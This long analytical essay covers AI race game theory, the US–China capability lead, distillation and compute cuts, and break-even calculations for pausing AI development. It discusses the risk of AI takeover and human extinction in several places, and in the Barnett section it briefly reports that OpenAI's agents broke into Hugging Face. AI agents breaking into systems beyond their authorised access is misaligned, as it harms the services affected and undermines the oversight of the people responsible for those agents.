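Now suppose both companies come to believe that AI built in a race has a probability q of causing a catastrophe, which would leave both with 0. Racing against a slower rival is then worth 4(1 − q), and racing against another racer is worth 1 − q. Once q is above one quarter, A gets less from racing against a slower rival than the 3 it would get from a joint slowdown. With q at one half, the payoffs become:

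| Stag hunt | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Neither company gains by racing if the other slows down, or by slowing down if the other races. With these numbers, A should slow down if it thinks the chance that B will do so is above one third. Inspectors who showed each company what the other was training might therefore be enough to bring about a slowdown, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company would race even after seeing the other slow down.

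The companies will slow down only if both believe in the danger. If B thinks the risk is zero, it will race whatever A does. A still puts the chance of catastrophe at one half, but it now gets 0.5 by racing and 0 by slowing down, so it races too.

The payoffs also depend on how bad losing is. Both tables give a company 0 when its rival wins, which makes losing as bad as a catastrophe. If A valued B's victory at 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, A would do better to slow down even while B raced.

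### Racing to the precipice

Real developers differ in skill and choose how many precautions to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both these features, with n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so once a team has won, only its own precautions affect the risk.

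A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the teams' *enmity*. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so the most skilled team usually wins if µ is large, and the most reckless team usually wins if µ is close to 0.

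Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. A win is worth se more to it than a rival's success, so it gains ε × se/µ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has added ε to the chance of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

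s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. With two teams, µ = 1 and total enmity, each team chooses s = ½, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams the share rises to 80 per cent. If the two teams halve their enmity, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

Teams that know only their own capability, c, choose a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams therefore take more precautions than less capable ones, but the most capable team still wins.

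When every team's capability is public, the leader's level of safety, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ, and on the enmity between the teams, e. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then expect to gain about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader takes that much care and no more. With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity (e = 1), the leader's AI is safe 30 per cent of the time. If the teams halve their enmity, the same lead makes it safe 60 per cent of the time, because losing matters less to the second team.

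The table gives the percentage of races that end in disaster, calculated from these results with µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| 5 | 1 | 60 | 67 | 67 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 | 44 | 45 |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a larger field then makes it more likely that the winner is highly skilled and therefore careful. In that case, with µ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

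Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that races are safest when no team knows its own position or its rivals', because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut corners on safety. They suggested that teams might sometimes do better to keep what they know to themselves, but added that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement would need. They preferred that teams merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims.

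In 2013 they thought the field was close to the case of complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores with every release, so each knows roughly who is ahead.

The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that a winner that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, that all safety work slows development, and that the first AI determines the whole outcome. But some safety work makes products more useful, and a company whose AI arrives second may still do well. If the advantage of coming first is smaller than the model assumes, developers have less reason to take risks.

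The model applies to both companies and countries, and the two races overlap. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the AI policy researcher Sihao Huang guessed that an engineer at Google DeepMind worries about Anthropic and OpenAI down the street, not about Baidu or Alibaba. An American law could bind all the American companies at once and penalise any that raced, but it would not cover Chinese companies.

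### How far ahead the United States is

Many Americans who would like to slow AI development fear that China would use a slowdown to take the lead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei wrote that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian governments. The position he described is much like that of the leader in the public race, which can be as careful as its lead allows.

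Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 2023 to the end of 2025, its researchers measured how long ago an American model had first beaten the score of that day's best Chinese model. The gap averaged seven months and was never shorter than four. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

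Epoch dates models by their public release. In a December 2026 analysis of an American slowdown, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that the true lead is about two months longer, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

Some measures from 2026 show a smaller gap. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the figure also roughly indicates China's position. NDTV reported that Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. However, the institute tested only skills in attacking and defending computers.

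The smallest figure for the gap between the best American and Chinese models, 2.7 per cent, is also the least informative. It comes from Stanford's annual AI Index, according to The Next Web (2026), and is based on scores of 1,503 and 1,464 from Arena, a website where users compare pairs of answers. The percentage is the 39-point difference divided by the lower score, which has little meaning because such ratings have no natural zero. On the usual scale for these ratings, a 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That lead is still narrow, but it reflects which answers people like, not how hard a problem a model can solve.

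The gap may have grown since then. In late 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that tighter rules on renting chips abroad and American defences against distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

### What China gains by following

How much the United States would lose by slowing down depends on why China is so close behind. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, buy specialised training data months later at a fraction of the price, and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk asks how much longer their lag would be if they could do none of this.

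It relies on figures from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The institute estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even after counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how abilities have risen with compute in the past, it concludes that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation lets the Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a lag of about 6.5 months, close to what Epoch observed.

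The institute based its estimate of distillation partly on experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used 800,000 examples from its most powerful model to train a small one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This shows that a weak model can learn a great deal from a strong one, but it is less clear how much a model already near the frontier would gain. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that one model's outputs do not always improve another, and that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying solutions and being scored on them. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation was widespread, but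 noted that it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI doubts another possible explanation for how close China is, that its researchers do more with each chip. He points out that companies with plenty of compute developed modern language models, reasoning models, and the laws that relate a model's size to its performance. A company with more chips can run more experiments, so he expects it to find improvements sooner. DeepSeek has found important efficiencies, but American companies can adopt them too.

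### What a cut in American compute would cost

The institute's figures give a rough estimate of how much each doubling of compute adds to the lead. ChinaTalk notes that each step up in ability takes several times as much compute as the one before. If the lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, a 13-month lead from a 16-fold advantage (four doublings) means that each doubling adds 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That is two doublings, or 6.5 months, so the figures are consistent.

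Halving American compute would reduce the ratio from 16 to 8 and take one doubling, or about 3.25 months, off the American lead. The remaining lead would depend on distillation. The table calculates it in months under three assumptions and is not a forecast.

| American compute | No distillation | Distillation recovers half the lead | Distillation always recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
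| One half | 9.75 | 4.9 | 3.25 |
| One quarter | 6.5 | 3.25 | 0 |

If distillation always recovered 6.5 months, the United States would lose its lead after giving up three quarters of its compute. But distillation should help less as the gap narrows, because a follower has less to learn from a leader who is barely ahead. If American companies prevented distillation altogether, they could give up three quarters of their compute and still be as far ahead as they are now. A country that wants to slow down without losing its lead therefore has good reason to prevent distillation first.

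The result depends heavily on the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent, a ratio of 5.3. That figure covers whole countries, not just leading companies. At 3.25 months per doubling of compute, this ratio implies a lead of about eight months without any distillation, close to the lag that Epoch measured. If 5.3 is the right ratio, distillation explains little of China's progress, and halving American compute would still shorten the lead by 3.25 months.

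A lasting limit would also reduce the lead more than a single cut. If the United States held its compute constant while China's kept growing, every doubling of Chinese compute would take another 3.25 months off the lead. If American progress ran at half speed while China's continued at its current pace, a seven-month lead would be gone in 14 months. ChinaTalk forecasts a smaller loss because it expects Chinese progress to slow as well once American companies produce fewer advances to copy. It concludes that limits on inputs such as compute, or on the use of AI to do AI research, would eliminate a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

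Most demands from safety advocates would have a much smaller effect than a 50 per cent cut. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the effect of the concrete demands at perhaps 1 to 2 per cent. If that means 2 per cent of compute, the same formula gives a loss of about three days.

### Holding back releases

ChinaTalk also considers a rule under which companies could build as fast as they liked but would have to test each model for longer before releasing it. Such a rule would affect China differently, because Chinese developers mostly learn from models they can use. If an American company released a model six months later, Chinese developers would have to wait that much longer to start copying it.

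Suppose Chinese companies can match a released American model 6.5 months after it comes out, and without copying they would be 13 months behind the best American systems. Delaying American releases by three months would leave them 9.5 months behind the best unreleased model, and a six-month delay would leave them 12.5 months behind. In both cases, the gap between *released* models would stay at 6.5 months. Delays beyond 6.5 months would add nothing, because Chinese companies would then do better on their own than by copying. This is a best case for the United States, since ideas can leak through spies, departing employees and gossip before a model is released. ChinaTalk claims only that release delays would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it.

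Limits on compute slow the growth of AI's abilities but reduce the lead. Release delays protect the lead, but ChinaTalk does not count them as pacing because they do not slow that growth. Delays give testers more time and keep dangerous abilities from the public for longer, though the company can still use the system for its own research. Governments could combine the two policies. American companies would lose revenue under either, but ChinaTalk doubts that all of the lost business would go to Chinese rivals.

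On this evidence, ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate alone, without waiting for an agreement with China.

### The case against slowing down

While he was at the White House, David Sacks argued against a slowdown, saying the United States was only six to nine months ahead, "so really, every month counts." Some recent measurements put the lead at four months, and if they are right, halving American compute would use up most of it. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap "narrow and fragile" in the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third on one index of model intelligence. By September, newer American models had pushed it to ninth. A slowdown would have made it harder for American companies to release those models so quickly.

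The American advantage in chips also depends on policy. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will supply about two thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, smuggle others and rent many more in foreign data centres. China could gain more compute if a future president relaxed the export rules or smugglers found new routes. If the United States had also given up compute out of caution, both changes would reduce the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and doubling China's compute would reduce it as much as halving America's.

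China's position could also improve with time. Its chipmakers are improving, its electricity supply is far larger than America's, and by one count more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario has America winning, concedes that China "will be in a strong position" if AI does not begin rapidly improving itself until the 2030s. A slowdown of several years could therefore set the United States back much more than the calculation for a single cut suggests. If distillation matters less than ChinaTalk believes, China's progress comes mainly from its own work and would continue whatever American companies did.

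The loss might also be permanent, because the first country to build AI far beyond human ability could gain lasting military and economic dominance. An authoritarian government could use that dominance against its own citizens and everyone else. Someone who thinks this even moderately likely can accept every estimate in ChinaTalk's analysis and still refuse to give up three months. Because of this danger, Anthropic urges tighter export controls and action against distillation so that democracies keep their advantage in compute. Amodei wants a larger lead to have more room to slow down.

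Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, thinks that Americans overestimate several of China's strengths. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and abundant power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. These points weaken fears about the next year or two more than fears about the 2030s, when China may make better chips.

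Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI laboratory from copying other companies' models through distillation. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese news outlet's paraphrase of his reasons, which were that distillation could keep narrowing the gap with the leading models but would hardly let ByteDance overtake them. That supports the idea that a follower slows when the leader does. But ByteDance could also do more original research instead, which would make it a stronger rival during an American slowdown.

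Some people who warn about China have not acted as though every month mattered. Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to sell China more chips. Huang argues, perhaps correctly, that this keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But anyone who opposes halving American compute because of China should be just as worried about sales that would double China's compute.

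It is also uncertain whether a lead of a few months would be decisive. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim argued that the best model each country can build matters less than its total compute, because a country with more chips can run more copies of its AI for more people. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) argues that the idea of a single race is too simple. It says Chinese policymakers care a great deal about cheap and efficient models, wide adoption, and AI in physical machines such as robots, and that a country can lead in these areas even if its most advanced models trail.

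An intelligence explosion would both strengthen the case against slowing down and make racing more dangerous. Months would matter far more, because a small lead could become a large one, and a country that slowed down too early could lose for good. But the winner's precautions would also matter most then, and it would have the least time to take them. If AI keeps improving at a steadier pace, losing three months would probably do little harm, since the United States could catch up later.

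When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with a slowdown, none had a clear answer. Without a figure, supporters of racing can call any lead too small, whether seven months or 13. Advocates of pacing could respond by naming a figure and saying in advance what they would do if the lead fell below it.

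## What delay costs and what it buys

Even if a country could slow AI without losing its lead, the delay could do harm. If advanced AI would bring cures for diseases sooner, delaying it would let more people die of them. Andreessen claimed that slowing AI leads to deaths but gave no estimate. Others have since estimated the harm, which makes it possible to calculate how much safer a year of delay would have to make AI to be justified.

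### Barnett's case for speed

In January 2026, Matthew Barnett, who co-founded a start-up that aims to automate work, made a moral argument for accelerating AI that does not rely on AI being unstoppable. He expects acceleration to bring faster medical progress and greater prosperity to billions of people now alive. He gives these near-term effects the most weight because he thinks they are the only ones anyone can forecast. He puts little trust in claims about the next billion years, since housing experts have plenty of data and still disagree about what a policy will do in twenty.

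Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he says nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime. That figure is too high, since about 600 million people die in ten years at the current rate. His conclusion still holds, because cutting the risk by one point would save an expected 82 million lives, one per cent of everyone alive.

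He also doubts that delay would make AI safer. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safe because people used them, found the faults and fixed them, and he thinks AI models have improved in the same way. But nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone, as engineers learn from a plane crash. Barnett sees no evidence that today's models only pretend to behave well. He wrote that before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although someone who believes in learning from use could call the break-in a useful lesson that did little harm.

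Some people hope to speed up specialised medical tools, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, while slowing general-purpose AI. Barnett thinks this would fail. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they depended on industries that did not yet exist, including large-scale production of liquid helium. He expects a cure for ageing to need similarly broad progress. He thinks general-purpose AI can provide it, but concedes that the same usefulness makes such AI dangerous. If specialised tools can deliver most of the medical advances, delaying general-purpose AI would hold back medicine much less.

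### The break-even calculation

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose that safe advanced AI would prevent every one of those deaths, so that a year's delay costs 60 million lives. Counting only people alive now, the delay pays for itself if it cuts the chance that AI kills everyone by at least

60 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.73 percentage points

A lag between the arrival of AI and the first cures makes little difference, because delaying AI by a year also delays the cures by a year.

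If AI would prevent only a share f of deaths, and extinction is W times as bad as the loss of everyone now alive, the threshold becomes 0.73 × f ÷ W. W is 1 for someone who counts only present people and rises with the weight given to future ones. The table shows how many percentage points a one-year delay must cut from extinction risk.

| Deaths that AI would prevent | Only present people count (W = 1) | W = 2 | W = 100 |
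|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| Half | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.004 |
| One in ten | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.0007 |

The top row is an upper limit, since medicine would not end war or every accident. The table also treats all deaths as equal losses, which makes sense if AI would end ageing and give an 80-year-old centuries of life. If AI gave each person it saved only ten more years, while extinction took an average of 40 years from each person, the threshold in the top left cell would fall from 0.73 to 0.18.

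The benefit of waiting also shrinks as safety researchers solve the easier problems. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at 10 per cent and each year of research removes a fifth of the remaining risk. The first year removes 2 percentage points, the second 1.6, the fifth 0.82 and the sixth 0.66. With a threshold of 0.73 points, each of the first five years of delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, but the sixth would not. If research removed only a twentieth of the remaining risk each year, the first year would remove half a point, and even that year of delay would cause more deaths than it prevented.

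### When future people count

Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that safety matters far more than speed to anyone who counts future people equally. A civilisation that spread through space could support more than 10²³ human lives. Every year of delay wastes some of that potential, because stars burn without anyone using their energy. But stars last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years wastes only a tiny fraction of it, while extinction loses all of it. By Bostrom's calculation, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

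Barnett replies that Bostrom's argument fits an asteroid better than AI. An asteroid could leave the Earth lifeless, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive, build their own civilisation and perhaps settle the stars. He considers human extinction in that case an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but not the loss of an astronomical future. His reply works only if the lives of those AI systems would be worth about as much as human lives. He thinks they could be, and regards the opposite view as a confusion about consciousness. Someone who sees only a 50% chance that such a civilisation would lack conscious experience must still count half of Bostrom's enormous number as an expected loss.

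Barnett's point about uncertainty applies better to a policy's side effects than to extinction. Nobody knows how a delay would change politics in the year 3000, but extinction would certainly leave no humans to benefit from anything. His doubts do fully apply to whether a delay would prevent extinction, which remains uncertain.

Even someone who cares only about the distant future should not delay AI forever, because other disasters could strike in the meantime. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching AI against these background dangers. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of delay reduces the risk from AI by more than the other dangers add. If nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers together had a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, a year's delay would have to reduce AI risk by about 0.1 percentage points to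 be worthwhile, however many future people were counted. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity.

### How long to wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examined the question again, this time considering only people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch would kill everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy when

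(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would fall to 33 per cent. Both figures compare launching at once with never launching, so they are not an argument against a pause.

To find the best delay, Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining risk each year. The launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is then t years away, where

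t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance of catastrophe from an immediate launch, r is −ln(1 − g), and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months.

That answer depends on a death rate that is too high for short delays. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5 per cent (1 in 40) chance of dying each year, more than three times the actual rate of 0.73 per cent. Most deaths come in old age, so far fewer of today's people would die during a short delay than he assumes. The table compares some of the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with those the same formula gives at the actual rate.

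| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | Bostrom's best delay | Best delay at the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 6.8 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8.1 months | 11.7 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The last column somewhat overstates the longest delay, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even after correcting for this, a 20 per cent risk that falls slowly justifies waiting for years rather than months. A low risk that falls slowly still justifies no delay, as Barnett would say.

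Other assumptions also change the eight-month figure. It grows to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay falls to zero. If people are averse to risk as well, it rises to 1.1 years. Bostrom adds that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

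In another version of the model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers can study the finished system. They remove risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months and 25 per cent a year for the next twelve. In one such scenario, where AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20 per cent, the best choice is to pause for about nine months before launch. If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, they would hurry and launch 3.7 years earlier than by default. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

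This advice depends on a burst of safety progress that Bostrom assumes but has not measured. Many of the recommended pauses last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, which is when his two fast phases end. If researchers need years of slower work before they can make good use of a finished system, rushing to build it would mean losing that work. Bostrom also accepts that medicine could make waiting much less harmful, even without AGI. He thinks a 50-year delay might make sense if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, but he does not estimate how likely that is.

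Bostrom writes that his analysis supports no particular policy. Within days, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summed it up more boldly in *Import AI 445* as "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though he added that slowing down near the end of development might make sense.

In the comments beneath *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that the calculation omits much of what living people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Another commenter pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that it is correct to count only existing people, but that doing so may form part of a more plausible view. Many accelerationists argue from the interests of people alive today,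 so the calculation is a fair test of their case. It shows that the right delay depends mainly on how large the risk is and how quickly research reduces it.

### Whether growth justifies the risk

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He imagined a planner who must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people, and the planner accepts far more risk if AI also lowers death rates.

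In a simplified calculation, how long a planner should run AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose AI raises consumption at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year and carries a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, and that a year of life today is worth six times what a person consumes in it. The planner should switch the AI off when another year of growth would add less to welfare than another year of risk would take away. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, the planner stops after 40 years, when people consume 55 times as much as before and the cumulative extinction risk has reached 33 per cent. If each doubling is worth half as much as the previous one, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a cumulative risk of about 4 per cent.

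Longer lives can justify risks that greater wealth cannot, at least for people who are already comfortable. A second car is usually worth less than the first, but few people would say that a fortieth healthy year is worth much less than a thirty-ninth. An accelerationist who expects AI to cure ageing therefore has a much stronger case than one who expects it to bring mostly cheaper goods and more entertainment.

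### Whether the two sides want the same thing

In *Winning the power to lose*, Grace (2025) argues that accelerationists and safety advocates mostly want the same outcome. In the essay, first published in her newsletter, *world spirit sock stack*, in November 2024, she compares an accelerationist victory to a dog escaping its owner onto a road. If the dog wants to live, whether it has really won depends on the traffic. She also recalls a long drive in her childhood when she kept refastening her little brother's seatbelt and he kept taking it off. She happened to be winning that struggle when a van hit the car, and he survived. In the same way, she writes, everyone loses if people abandon AI over an imaginary danger or if a real one kills them.

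In a comment on Grace's essay, Barnett wrote that his disagreements with others are often about values as well as facts. People who agree on every forecast can still differ over how bad it is to let their parents die while waiting for better medicine. He also says he does not particularly favour humans over AI systems in the distant future, whereas most safety advocates do. On the facts, he puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4 per cent, and doubts that a one-year pause would meaningfully lower it.

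Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, answered that a well-timed two-year pause could cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a half, or perhaps a third. He would start the pause once AI systems could do the safety research themselves. He would accept a one-year delay if it cut existential risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. He would accept a cut of just 0.002 points if deaths during the delay were the only harm, but he worries that a war or another shock in the meantime could leave AI in worse hands. Barnett suspects that the threshold would be closer to 1 point under ordinary moral views.

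This large difference in values often does not affect the decision. If a two-year pause halved Barnett's 4 per cent risk, it would remove 2 points. The deaths during the pause would be equivalent to 1.46 points, even if AI would have prevented all of them. By this calculation Barnett should support the pause, using his own estimate of the danger and counting only people alive now. If the pause removed a third of the risk, or 1.33 points, the reduction would be slightly too small to justify it. If it removed no risk, both men would have reason to oppose it. The difference in values matters when a pause would remove only a little risk, say 0.05 points a year, because Greenblatt might then accept the deaths and Barnett would not.

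Grace is therefore right about much of the dispute, and her view fits the podcast study, in which most root disagreements were about causes and forecasts. But people who share the same goals can still disagree about who has the right to take the risk. Another reader, David Patterson, imagined injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with a drug that had a 10 per cent chance of killing her and a 50 per cent chance of extending her life to 200 years. The injection would raise the girl's life expectancy, but her mother would still be furious that he had not asked.

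### If a pause never ended

The break-even calculation assumes that a pause ends on time. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, either openly or through repeated extensions. Each time the launch date arrived, officials could find the immediate risk too frightening and postpone again, which he compares to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. Grace has since argued that the danger of never restarting is small.

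Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent matters if AI would extend lives as much as Bostrom assumes. Without superintelligence, each person would lose 1,360 of a possible 1,400 years, almost as much as if they died at its launch. A 2 per cent chance of a permanent pause would therefore cancel out the benefit of reducing extinction risk by almost 2 percentage points. If AI would add only 20 years to a remaining 40, people would lose a third as many years from a permanent pause as from extinction.

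Past restraints suggest that long pauses are a greater danger than permanent ones. The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted only months, but the halts to strep vaccine trials and American reactor orders lasted about three decades. Those halts also ended, which supports Grace's view. But many people now alive would die before a 30-year halt to AI ended. Future generations would lose little from such a halt if it ended and nothing else destroyed civilisation first.

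Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement. The risk of this is greater if one developer dominates or an international body controls the timing. A company that uses its lead to take extra precautions has to resume when its rivals catch up, but a strictly enforced global treaty would stop development everywhere, so no rival would force it to resume. The arrangement that best prevents cheating is therefore also the most likely to last too long. A treaty that lapsed unless renewed would reduce that risk, but a government that disliked the pause could wait for the expiry date.

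## Secrecy about models and methods as a safety measure

Some people who fear advanced AI try to slow its spread by keeping models and methods secret. They can start with their own work, without a treaty or law. Accelerationists reply that secrets about AI never last, so secrecy hampers careful researchers without stopping anyone else. Who is right depends on the kind of secret. A model's weights are easier to protect than a research idea, because the weights fill an enormous file that a company can restrict access to, while an idea can fit in a sentence and several people may think of it independently.

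### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published rules for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A cipher's design tends to leak because many people build and use it, and an army may need years to replace the design but can change a key overnight.

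*Security through obscurity* means hoping that attackers will not find out how a system works or where its flaws are. *Access control* lets in only approved people, and good access control works even when outsiders understand it. Banks protect payments with the Advanced Encryption Standard, a cipher whose full design is public. Cryptographers spent years publicly trying to break the candidate ciphers before the American government adopted the standard in 2001.

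Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this experience to AI in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*. They concede that hiding a design helps, since an attacker first has to work it out, but they object to making obscurity the main protection because it creates a false sense of security. In a longer version of the paper, they add that a flaw is a vulnerability whether or not anyone has published a way to exploit it.

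### What AI developers have kept secret

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had released their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The staged release gave researchers nine months to study the model and build detectors for its text. But GPT-2 was too weak to do much harm, so the episode shows little about how well a delay would work for a dangerous model.

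The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, went further in November 2018 and made most of its research private by default. It worried that its results might help others build powerful AI, and it wanted its researchers to think without asking whether each idea was safe to share. Two years later it announced that the research had largely failed. Outsiders cannot tell whether more criticism would have helped the research succeed.

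Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in 2019 that he had copied GPT-2, but then decided not to release the copy. He later co-founded Conjecture, a London AI safety company with one of the most detailed secrecy policies in the field. The policy covers any information that could speed up the arrival of AGI. Conjecture labels every project secret, private or public, and keeps a written list of the people who know about each secret project. Staff may share private information with named groups, and by default they discuss secret and private work aloud instead of in writing. Anyone, including a founder, who leaks on purpose loses their job.

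Conjecture justifies these rules with a calculation. If each person keeps a secret with probability p, independently of the others, n people all keep it with probability pⁿ. Thirty people who are each 95 per cent reliable have a 21 per cent chance of keeping a secret, which rises to 74 per cent if each is 99 per cent reliable. Five people who are each 95 per cent reliable have a 77 per cent chance. If all 1,000 employees of a laboratory knew a secret, each would need to be 99.93 per cent reliable for an even chance of keeping it.

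The policy also forbids staff to reveal Conjecture's interest in a technique that others have already published, because doing so draws attention to the technique. A halt in publication can also draw attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

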